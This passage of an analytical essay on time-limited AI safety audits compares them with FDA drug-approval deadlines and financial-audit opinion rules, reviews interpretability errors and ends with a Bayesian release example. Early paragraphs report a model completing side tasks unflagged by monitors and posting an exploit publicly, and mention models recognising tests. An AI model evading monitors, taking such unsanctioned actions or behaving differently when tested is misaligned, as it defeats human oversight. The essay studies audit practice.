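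The stages also produce evidence. Monitored internal use revealed the Mythos Preview incidents, and Anthropic used what it learned to improve the final model. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, concluded in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that evaluation before deployment is still necessary but "cannot be the center of gravity for control". On this view, a short audit is tolerable if close monitoring follows it.

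Monitoring helps only if it catches the problem in time to act. The 24-hour review found that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor flagging them. Some of the incidents, such as posting an exploit on public websites, were over before anyone could intervene. Anthropic's risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and an auditor with an open finding can do the same. If the worst plausible outcome is that users get some dishonest answers, the company can withdraw or retrain the model, but an alarm raised an hour after a model leaks its own weights is not much use.

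Developers also point to disclosure. Because Anthropic published the Opus 4.7 result and the reviewer's remark about time pressure, customers could decide whether to trust the model with sensitive work, and outside researchers could look for the explanation that the company had not had time to find. But readers still depend on the company to include awkward results, and someone with only an hour for the 232-page Opus 4.7 card will probably read the opening summaries, some of which were milder than the detailed findings.

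## Deadlines in drug review and financial auditing

System cards describe only a handful of audits, too few to measure how deadlines affect reviewers' judgement. Drug regulators and accountants have much longer records. American officials have approved hundreds of new drugs under target dates, and the safety problems that emerged afterwards provide a rough check on those decisions. Researchers have asked financial auditors about their shortcuts since the 1970s, and the accounting profession has rules on what to report when an auditor can't get enough evidence.

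### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff, and set target times in return. The FDA had six months for priority drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest, cut to ten in 1997. It had to decide nine in ten applications on time. No law forces the FDA to meet these deadlines, but Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that by missing them it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Reviews did get faster. The average fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, as reported in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under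 Deadlines Set by Congress...*

Daniel Carpenter had first studied the safety of these decisions with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in a paper that the New England Journal of Medicine published in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved near the deadline more often left the market later for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

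The FDA immediately objected, saying it could not replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, said that the vast majority of approvals come on the deadline or shortly before it. In a letter to the journal, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said that the FDA's records contained errors too. The correction barely changed the result. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, among drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 approved near a deadline had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original paper had put the first figure at 14%.

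In the corrected data, only 28% of the drugs count as near-deadline approvals, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides evidently classified drugs differently, and this could matter a great deal because so few drugs had safety problems. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with safety problems in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

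### The reanalysis and the replies

Carpenter and colleagues (2012) studied 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, and counted an approval as near the deadline if it came in the last two months before it. They adjusted for the disease the drug treats, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Safety alerts were also more common for these drugs. Manufacturers discontinued more of their dosage forms, but that difference was not statistically significant.

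The estimates are imprecise. The paper's standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Carpenter and colleagues also matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, which makes the result less dependent on the statistical model. They acknowledge that matching can't remove unrecorded differences between the drugs.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that its data still contained clear errors. After correcting both problems, they found a relationship that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the letter criticizing the 2008 paper. All three then worked on *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017),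 by Schick, Miller and colleagues, which used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and also found no association between the timing of approval and later problems. But only 11 of the drugs had been withdrawn and 30 had received new boxed warnings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

A separate group, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), did find that drugs approved near a deadline had more safety events, at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). Their study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. It included biological drugs such as antibodies, and it counted FDA safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals. Its 123 events gave it more data, but many of them were less serious than a withdrawal.

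Two research groups have found the association, but analysts using the FDA's data have not. The FDA has a stake in the answer, but it also has the best access to its own records.

### What a cluster of approvals can show

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug in each month of review if it had not already done so. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this chance was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and fell to a twelfth of the peak by month eight. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in month twelve, and moved to month ten when the deadline changed to ten months.

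Showing that the deadlines made the decisions worse is much harder. Suppose later safety problems affect 5% of straightforward drugs and 15% of difficult ones, however long the review takes. If reviewers finish the straightforward drugs early and need all the available time for the difficult ones, the drugs approved near the deadline will have three times the rate of problems, even though the deadline made none of them more dangerous. The 5% and 15% rates are the ones in the corrected 2008 figures.

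Adjusting for priority status and type of disease removes some of this effect, but reviewers may know a drug is difficult for reasons that aren't in any database. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later problems, which fits this explanation. A short review can hardly make a drug safer, so the FDA most likely finished quickly with drugs that raised few doubts.

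Comparing all drugs before and after 1992 avoids the sorting problem. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, again including Nardinelli, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. This counts against a large overall effect, but the law that set the deadlines also paid for more reviewers, who may have made up for any harm from rushing.

The best evidence that rushing itself does harm comes from deadlines that no rule imposed. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Nearly 19% came in December, compared with the 8% or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.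 The researchers think regulators were trying to finish pending work before these dates. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects, and the excess was larger in years when December was especially busy.

Sorting is a less likely explanation here because a drug's difficulty has no obvious connection with the calendar. Cohen and colleagues also found no sign that December's drugs were more novel or that companies timed their applications to get a December review. Their measure of harm is weaker than the others, though, because a popular drug gets more adverse reports just by having more users. They could adjust for this with the American drugs, and the pattern remained.

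Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last steps of a review, when officials write the label and consult outside experts. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines led them to rush the labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go to an advisory committee. This effect appeared strongest just before a deadline, but that pattern was statistically significant in only one of two models. An AI audit has similar last steps, including checking the alarms and recording what the evidence does not cover.

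These studies include only drugs that the FDA approved, so they can't show how often the agency rejected good ones or how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. For an AI developer, they justify watching a model more closely after a last-minute approval, but not assuming that the approval was wrong.

### Financial auditors who sign off early

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts are free of serious misstatements. The work has many small steps, such as confirming a debt with the customer who owes it, and the firm budgets hours for each part of the job. Premature sign-off means marking a step as complete without finishing it or recording what was left out. It is worse than admitting that time ran out, because whoever reviews the file will believe that the evidence exists.

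Skipping audit steps is common, at least by auditors' own accounts. In a survey for the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, an American inquiry that reported in 1978, more than half of the respondents said they had done it. When Coram, Ng and Woodliff surveyed Australian auditors in 2003, nearly two-thirds admitted to at least sometimes taking shortcuts that reduced the quality of their work, a broader category that includes accepting weak explanations from a client. These figures don't measure how often each auditor does it, since someone who skipped one step in ten years and someone who skips one every week can give the same answer. Some auditors who skip steps will also not admit it.

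Auditors generally take more shortcuts when budgets are tighter, but researchers disagree about the tightest budgets. Kelley and Margheim (1990) found that shortcuts became less common when a budget was impossible to meet, perhaps because staff stopped trying and reported the overrun. Otley and Pierce (1996), who surveyed senior staff at large Irish firms, found no such decline. If Kelley and Margheim are right, the most dangerous deadline is one that an auditor can only just meet by taking shortcuts.

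Experiments can separate the effect of a tight time budget from the kind of person who finds it tight, which surveys can't do. McDaniel (1990) gave auditors the same task with different amounts of time, and found that those under more pressure worked faster but less accurately. In an experiment by Braun (2000), auditors under greater pressure recorded the number and size of errors as well as others did, but were less likely to notice signs of fraud in those errors, which was outside their assigned task. The team that reviewed Mythos Preview in 24 hours had a similar problem, because the short window encouraged it to look for blatant failures.

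Auditors can also try to save time where mistakes matter least. Coram, Ng and Woodliff tested this in 2004 by varying the time budget and the risk that an item was misstated. They studied two shortcuts, accepting doubtful evidence and cutting a sample short. Higher risk made auditors under time pressure more careful about one shortcut but not consistently about both, so a partner cannot always rely on staff to protect the risky items.

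An interpretability auditor signs off early by labelling a feature "tested" after reading a few of the texts that activate it, when the plan called for a steering experiment. The damage is easy to prevent if auditors can mark each step in the log as finished, partly finished or untouched, and nobody is penalised for using the last two.

### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) sets out how financial auditors should report when they can't give a company's accounts a clean opinion. The American equivalents are AU-C 705 for private companies and AS 3105 for listed ones.

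A shortage of time alone does not trigger these rules. Under a related standard, ISA 200, an auditor may not skip a procedure that has no alternative, or accept weak evidence, solely because of difficulty, time or cost. An auditor who can't carry out the planned procedure must first look for another one. For example, an auditor who missed the year-end count of a warehouse may be able to count the stock in February and work backwards through the deliveries and sales. The opinion changes only if no alternative gives enough evidence.

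The auditor then considers whether the errors that might have gone undetected could be material or pervasive. Errors are material if they are large or important enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. They are pervasive if they are not confined to particular items, if they are confined but could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if they concern disclosures that are fundamental to understanding the accounts.

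Suppose a bicycle maker has assets of £40 million, and its auditor has set the threshold for materiality at £1 million.

- The company has lost the invoices for £100,000 of repairs. Even if the whole amount were wrong, it would not be material, so the auditor can still give a clean opinion.
- The auditor could not verify the stock in one warehouse, recorded at £3 million. An error there could be material, but it would be confined to stock and the profit figure that depends on it. The auditor gives a **qualified opinion**, which says that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of this gap.
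- A cyberattack has destroyed the records of sales, purchases and stock. Errors could be anywhere in the accounts, so the auditor issues a **disclaimer of opinion**, which says that the auditor was unable to form one.

Missing evidence on a single item can also lead to a disclaimer. If nine-tenths of an investment company's assets is a stake in one foreign business, and the auditor can't see that business's books, the rest of the accounts are of little use to a reader.

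The same tests apply when the auditor has enough evidence and it shows that the accounts are wrong.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The second row concerns what could be wrong, whether or not the auditor expects it to be. The bicycle maker's auditor has to qualify the opinion even if he or she is fairly sure that the £3 million of stock exists.

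If the company's managers caused the gap, for instance by refusing to let the auditor contact customers, the auditor must ask them to reconsider and then take the matter to the board. If the gap's possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor should resign where the law and the timetable allow it, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under AS 3105, which is stricter, auditors should ordinarily disclaim if the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit.

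An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot give a clean opinion on one part of them, because readers might take it as reassurance about the rest. The auditor must still describe any other problem that would have required a modified opinion. Under the same rule, an AI auditor who could not reach an overall conclusion would report the problems found but would not clear individual parts of the system.

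### Applying these rules to AI audits

The test for pervasiveness is probably the most useful part of ISA 705 for an interrupted AI audit, because it sorts gaps by how many conclusions they could affect. Suppose an auditor has tested a coding assistant in everything except sessions longer than four hours. The gap affects only those sessions, so the auditor could give an all-clear for shorter ones and state the exception next to it. If the auditor has instead found signs that the model recognises tests, and has had no time to learn whether this changes its behaviour, every behavioural test in the audit is in doubt. The auditor should then issue the equivalent of a disclaimer of opinion, even if the model passed every test.

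A financial auditor can make this judgement more easily because the accounts list every item, so the auditor knows what was left unchecked and roughly how much money is involved. Nobody has such a list for a language model's behaviours. Anthropic realised only after the 24-hour review that its tests had lacked very long sessions, so a qualified opinion written that day could not have included this gap.

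AI auditors also have no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. Financial auditors check accounts against published accounting rules, and can express most errors in money and add them up. An AI auditor has no common unit for adding a tendency to flatter users to a small chance of sabotage. The developer and auditor can at least agree before the audit starts on thresholds for particular problems, such as a maximum rate of deception on a named set of tasks.

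AI audits also have few repeat cases. If the true rates of later problems were 15% for rushed approvals and 5% for others, a study would need about 140 cases in each group for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Drug researchers could wait for that many approvals and for the problems to appear, which took a median of 4.2 years for the affected drugs in the study by Downing and colleagues. But developers replace AI models within months, changing their training and tests in the process. Researchers may therefore never get a comparable estimate of how deadlines affect AI audits, and will have to rely on experiments with planted faults.

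The law requires many companies to publish audited accounts, so their auditors have to report something, and investors can see a disclaimer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it for lack of evidence, which gives the company a strong reason to let the auditor finish. An outside evaluator who has had a week with an AI model often has no legal duty to give a verdict, and the developer may control what appears in the system card. If no verdict appears, readers can't tell whether the evaluator ran out of time, lacked access or found something the developer preferred to leave out. Before the work begins, the evaluator and developer could sign a contract that commits the evaluator to publishing a verdict on each question by a fixed date, even if that verdict is "inconclusive".

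## Cases in which partial analysis misled people

Interpretability researchers have more often gone wrong by drawing conclusions from work that covered too little than by claiming work they hadn't done, as a financial auditor does when signing off early. The best-documented cases are useful because someone later did the missing work. They come from research rather than release audits, and most date from before 2025.

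### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues searched BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, for neurons with a recognisable meaning. They read the sentences that activated each neuron most, as researchers often do with SAE features.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" describes the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the language model BERT. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, so "song titles" looked like a good label. But among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events, and in a set of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

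Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons but in only 4 of the 29 random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 patterns across four datasets. Directions that mixed all the neurons in random proportions also produced patterns in 27 of 33 sets, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a particular neuron had a special role.

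Bolukbasi and colleagues traced most of the problem to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to each other and share a topic. Each dataset also covers a narrow range of language, so the group of sentences at the far end changes from one dataset to another.

Some neurons had a more stable meaning. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairings showed the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairings showed a steady trend in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Repeating the test on a second dataset would have quickly shown that the "song titles" label was misleading.

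Researchers developed SAEs partly because single neurons respond to unrelated things, but SAE features can mislead in a similar way. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that are more active on text containing reasoning than on other text. An auditor could easily label these "reasoning". The researchers first checked whether inserting particular tokens was enough to activate them. For the features that depended on more context, they had a language model look for counterexamples. It produced text that activated the features but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but suppressed the features. In the settings they studied, the features often responded to cues that accompany reasoning, such as wording, rather than to the reasoning itself. To catch this, an auditor has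 to look for counterexamples to a label as well as examples that fit it.

### Three explanations of one small network

Suppose a network is given two ways of shuffling five cards and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles a group, and the network is learning the group's operation. The network has one tiny hidden layer, and researchers can test it on every possible input.

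Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and read the answer off the product. Two patterns predicted by this explanation accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the main component the explanation predicted raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for guessing. Removing the parts the explanation treated as noise did no harm. They found similar results for seven mathematical groups and two kinds of network.

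Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues reported a different mechanism in the same kind of network (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023). They found that neurons sort shuffles into families called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to fifth place. Each neuron helps rule out one family, and the 25 combinations of card and place are enough to identify any shuffle. More than 99% of the neurons in their 228 networks showed signs of this sorting. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their explanation equally well, and they found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

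They then tested their own explanation by interfering with the network. Reversing the sign of the signals from one shuffle cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as they had predicted. Swapping the parts of the network that handle the first and second shuffles cut accuracy to 1%.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both explanations were incomplete. The network does contain the matrices from the first explanation, but they act by rearranging a small set of vectors, and this rearrangement produces the families from the second. Neither earlier team had worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer.

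"Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations" compares an earlier explanation of how small neural networks compose permutations, based on cosets, with a new one. The researchers turned each explanation into a compact proof, which guarantees a minimum accuracy even if the explanation is wrong. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation guaranteed nothing. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. For many of the networks where it failed, the researchers found that the mechanism differed from their description, so the proofs also showed which networks they did not yet understand.

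A guarantee of 0% does not prove the coset explanation false. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the explanation into a proof. Their stronger criticism is that when they repeated the interventions on a network the coset explanation could not fit, the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation.

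Such evidence can be very weak. Suppose an intervention has a 95% chance of giving the predicted result if an explanation is right and a 90% chance if its rival is right. One success multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by only 1.06. Ten independent successes multiply them by about 1.7, although a report listing ten confirmed predictions would look impressive. The first two teams needed a test for which the rival explanations predicted different results, or a case where the researchers already knew their own explanation was false.

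Later work has kept parts of both explanations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the 2024 paper as having unified them, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) returns to the mathematical objects that Chughtai and colleagues identified. An auditor who stopped in early 2023 could have correctly reported which components the network needed, but not how it used them.

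### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. By 2018, researchers had invented many ways of drawing these maps, often guided by how good the results looked. If a network recognises a bird and the map outlines the bird, people tend to conclude that the map shows what the network used.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look very different. With two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, the maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised.

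In another test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a trained network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Some others were harder to judge by eye. With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, so someone who looked only at the picture would have missed that the positive and negative values in the map no longer matched the original.

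Running the tool on a scrambled network would have caught the error, but researchers have since found limits to this check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task, and that Guided Backprop passes a modified version of the check. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) pointed out that uninformative maps can score well, and that even a good method's maps should stay somewhat similar after the network is scrambled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Passing does not show that a method's maps are useful, although failing is a reason to distrust the method for the task at hand.

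The check still catches problems, as it did in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of models that detect crop diseases. SmoothGrad highlighted the diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM did, so it looked like the better explanation. The researchers then randomised the model's final classifier and redrew the maps for 40 apple images. SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. Much of what SmoothGrad showed therefore came from the image and not from what the classifier had learned. In the 2018 tests with shuffled labels, SmoothGrad's maps had changed substantially, so an auditor cannot rely on a method's record with other models.

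### SAEs and random baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem goes well beyond saliency maps. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to social emotions. According to the paper, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

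*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) examined how researchers judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. When an SAE reproduces the activations accurately and its features are easy to label, researchers have often concluded that it has found the features the model uses.

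The first test used artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) each captured about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous feature could therefore have an SAE that reproduces activations well and still lacks that feature.

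Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so the team built baselines for these models. They trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values, or with the decoder allowed to move only a limited distance from a random start. The table compares these with ordinary SAEs, mostly on Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
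|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second measure, one language model wrote a label for each feature, and another used the label to predict which sentences would activate the feature. Random guessing would score 0.5. A high score shows that the label describes when the feature is active, but features in the baselines also scored high.

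The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than the table suggests. The baseline that matched them most closely on reproduction, labelling and editing had a decoder that could change during training. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so training could still supply up to 36% of its squared length. The stricter baselines reproduced only about 0.6 of the variation, and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 when the decoder was completely fixed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict against SAEs.

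An auditor can't treat a clear label, or even a successful edit, as proof that the model uses a feature. The auditor needs to know how often features from a partly random sparse autoencoder (SAE) would have given an equally good result. Training on more data may not settle the question. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that extra training data helps less and less, and that SAEs can work equally well without learning the same features.

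### A dispute about altered activations

Researchers often test a component by activation patching, which means copying its activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If copying a component's activations from that run into one about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably helps the model recall locations. Researchers can also copy a single direction within the activations, and can use an algorithm to search for one that changes the answer as intended.

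Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find a direction that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third. For an input of 1, the units hold 1, 0 and 1. The first unit never affects the output and the second is always zero, so the signal travels through the third.

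Suppose a researcher runs the network on 5, which gives unit values of 5, 0 and 5, and copies one direction from this run into the run on 1. The direction combines the first two units equally. After the patch, the units hold 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for 5, even though the patch didn't touch the third unit. The patch used the difference in the first unit to switch on the normally inactive second unit. Copying either unit separately would not have changed the output. Deleting the combined direction would not have revealed the problem, because that changes the output from 1 to 0 and makes the direction look essential.

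The same researchers found a similar case in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete a text in which Mary and John went shopping and John then gave some milk to someone, where the correct answer is "Mary". GPT-2 relies partly on the order in which the names appeared. A search found a direction in one of the MLP layers that seemed to carry this information, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed little to the task. The table compares this direction with one from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

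| Activations replaced | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part cannot affect the model's output. Removing it eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the other direction's. Patching the whole layer also helped test whether the layer carried the names' order. If it did, replacing all of it should have worked at least as well as replacing one direction.

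In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the patch reveals a fact about how networks represent information, and that a direction can be useful even if part of it is disconnected. They also applied the check to the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check appeared to reject a good explanation.

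That result depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the calculation in the reply leaves it short. Rescaling it to full length, as the original code does, gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes the check, but so does the misleading direction. The small network shows how a patch can mislead, but it can't show whether the check works.

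On GPT-2, the two sides mostly agreed about the numbers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search and also changed about 4% of answers through the MLP layer, compared with 70% through the residual stream. They read the 4% as a failure to find anything, since they often saw much higher figures elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues gave more weight to the 46.7% reduction in the log odds of the right name, because several components may share a job and three with effects of that size could together change the answer. The model initially favours the right name by about 33 to 1 and still favours it by about 6 to 1 after the reduction, so the effect can be large even though few answers change.

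The reply's objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, was stronger. That experiment fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the search could have succeeded without finding anything general. Testing each direction on new facts would have shown whether it generalized.

Both sides agree that this MLP layer contributes little to tracking the order of the names, which matters more to an auditor than their disagreement about the word. An auditor could report that changing the direction shifts the model's preference, but not that the model normally stores the order there.

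### What users make of explanations

Even an accurate explanation can mislead someone who does not understand it. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools and surveyed 197. They found that participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The tools explained much simpler models than today's language models, so the study is better evidence about how people treat explanations than about any current method. An auditor could check for this problem by asking readers of a draft report to explain its charts before they act on it.

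Understanding the tool may not be enough if the user does not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on planted flaws, such as a blurred background that appeared with a particular label. They tested three kinds of explanation, which show important parts of the input, relevant concepts or influential training examples. None was effective at detecting a flaw the user did not already know about, especially one that was hard to see. The methods that mark important parts of the input also sometimes indicated a flaw in models that did not have it.

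*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and concluded that some may detect unknown flaws after all. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. Explanations of a flawed model may differ measurably from those of a sound one without a person noticing the difference, much as the *AuditBench* agent overlooked a relevant SAE feature. Testing a tool on planted flaws its users don't know about would show whether they can find such flaws, and testing it on sound models would show how often they raise false alarms.

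### Would more time have helped?

The BERT error comes closest to a simple case of stopping too soon, since the researchers corrected it by applying the same procedure to other text. But spending more time on Quora questions would probably have made the wrong label seem better supported. An auditor with two hours left would learn more from a small sample of novels than from another 100,000 questions.

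The first explanation of the group networks was also unfinished, because it did not explain how the hidden layer worked. More of the same ablations would probably have continued to support it. Researchers made progress by studying how the neurons combined. The revised explanation appeared 20 months after the first, even though the network had only one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand its task. The researchers also had no release date to meet.

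In other cases, more time with the same method would have made matters worse by making the researchers more confident. Guided Backprop would have kept producing convincing maps however many images they tested. A longer search for a direction in GPT-2's MLP layer might have found one with a larger effect, but it would not have shown that the model normally uses that direction.

An auditor can prepare some of the missing checks before time runs short. A random baseline mainly tests the tool, so a developer can build one while the model is still in training and repeat the comparison on the final version. Each SAE in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, which is manageable for a model of that size but would take half of a 24-hour review. Other checks, such as trying a second dataset or patching a whole layer, need little preparation and can wait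 until the auditor has a finding to test.

These cases show how errors happen, but not how often. Researchers publish a reversal because it is surprising, and rarely write a paper about a label that turned out to be right. Some of the studies do contain rates. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose their neurons at random, so their results are evidence about BERT's final layer in general. But nobody can use these rates to estimate how many findings in a 2026 system card are wrong. For that, researchers would have to apply the same checks to a random sample of published findings and report which held up and which failed.

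## Choosing between release, delay and restriction

When an audit stops early, the developer can block the release, delay it while the auditor does more work, restrict access to a small group, or release the model to everyone and monitor it closely. The auditor can decline to give an opinion, as a financial auditor does with a disclaimer. That may be the honest verdict, but the developer still has to choose one of these options. The best choice depends on how likely the model still is to have a serious fault and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

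### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that, before the audit, there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious fault. Releasing the model causes a loss of 1,000 units if it is faulty and no loss if it is sound. Blocking it causes a loss of 10 units either way. The auditor's search never raises a false alarm.

Without an audit, the expected loss from release is 2% of 1,000, or 20, so blocking is better. Release becomes better once the chance of a fault falls below 1%.

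Now suppose the auditor searches and finds nothing. If the search would have found a share d of all such faults, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance of a fault as

0.02 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.02 × d)

The numerator is the chance that the model has a fault and the search misses it. The denominator is the chance that the search finds no fault, whether or not the model has one.

| Share of faults the search would find | Chance of a fault after finding nothing | Expected cost of release | Cheaper choice |
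|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5% | 15.1 | Block |
| 50% | 1.0% | 10.1 | Block, narrowly |
| 75% | 0.5% | 5.1 | Release |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.0 | Release |

### What more time is worth

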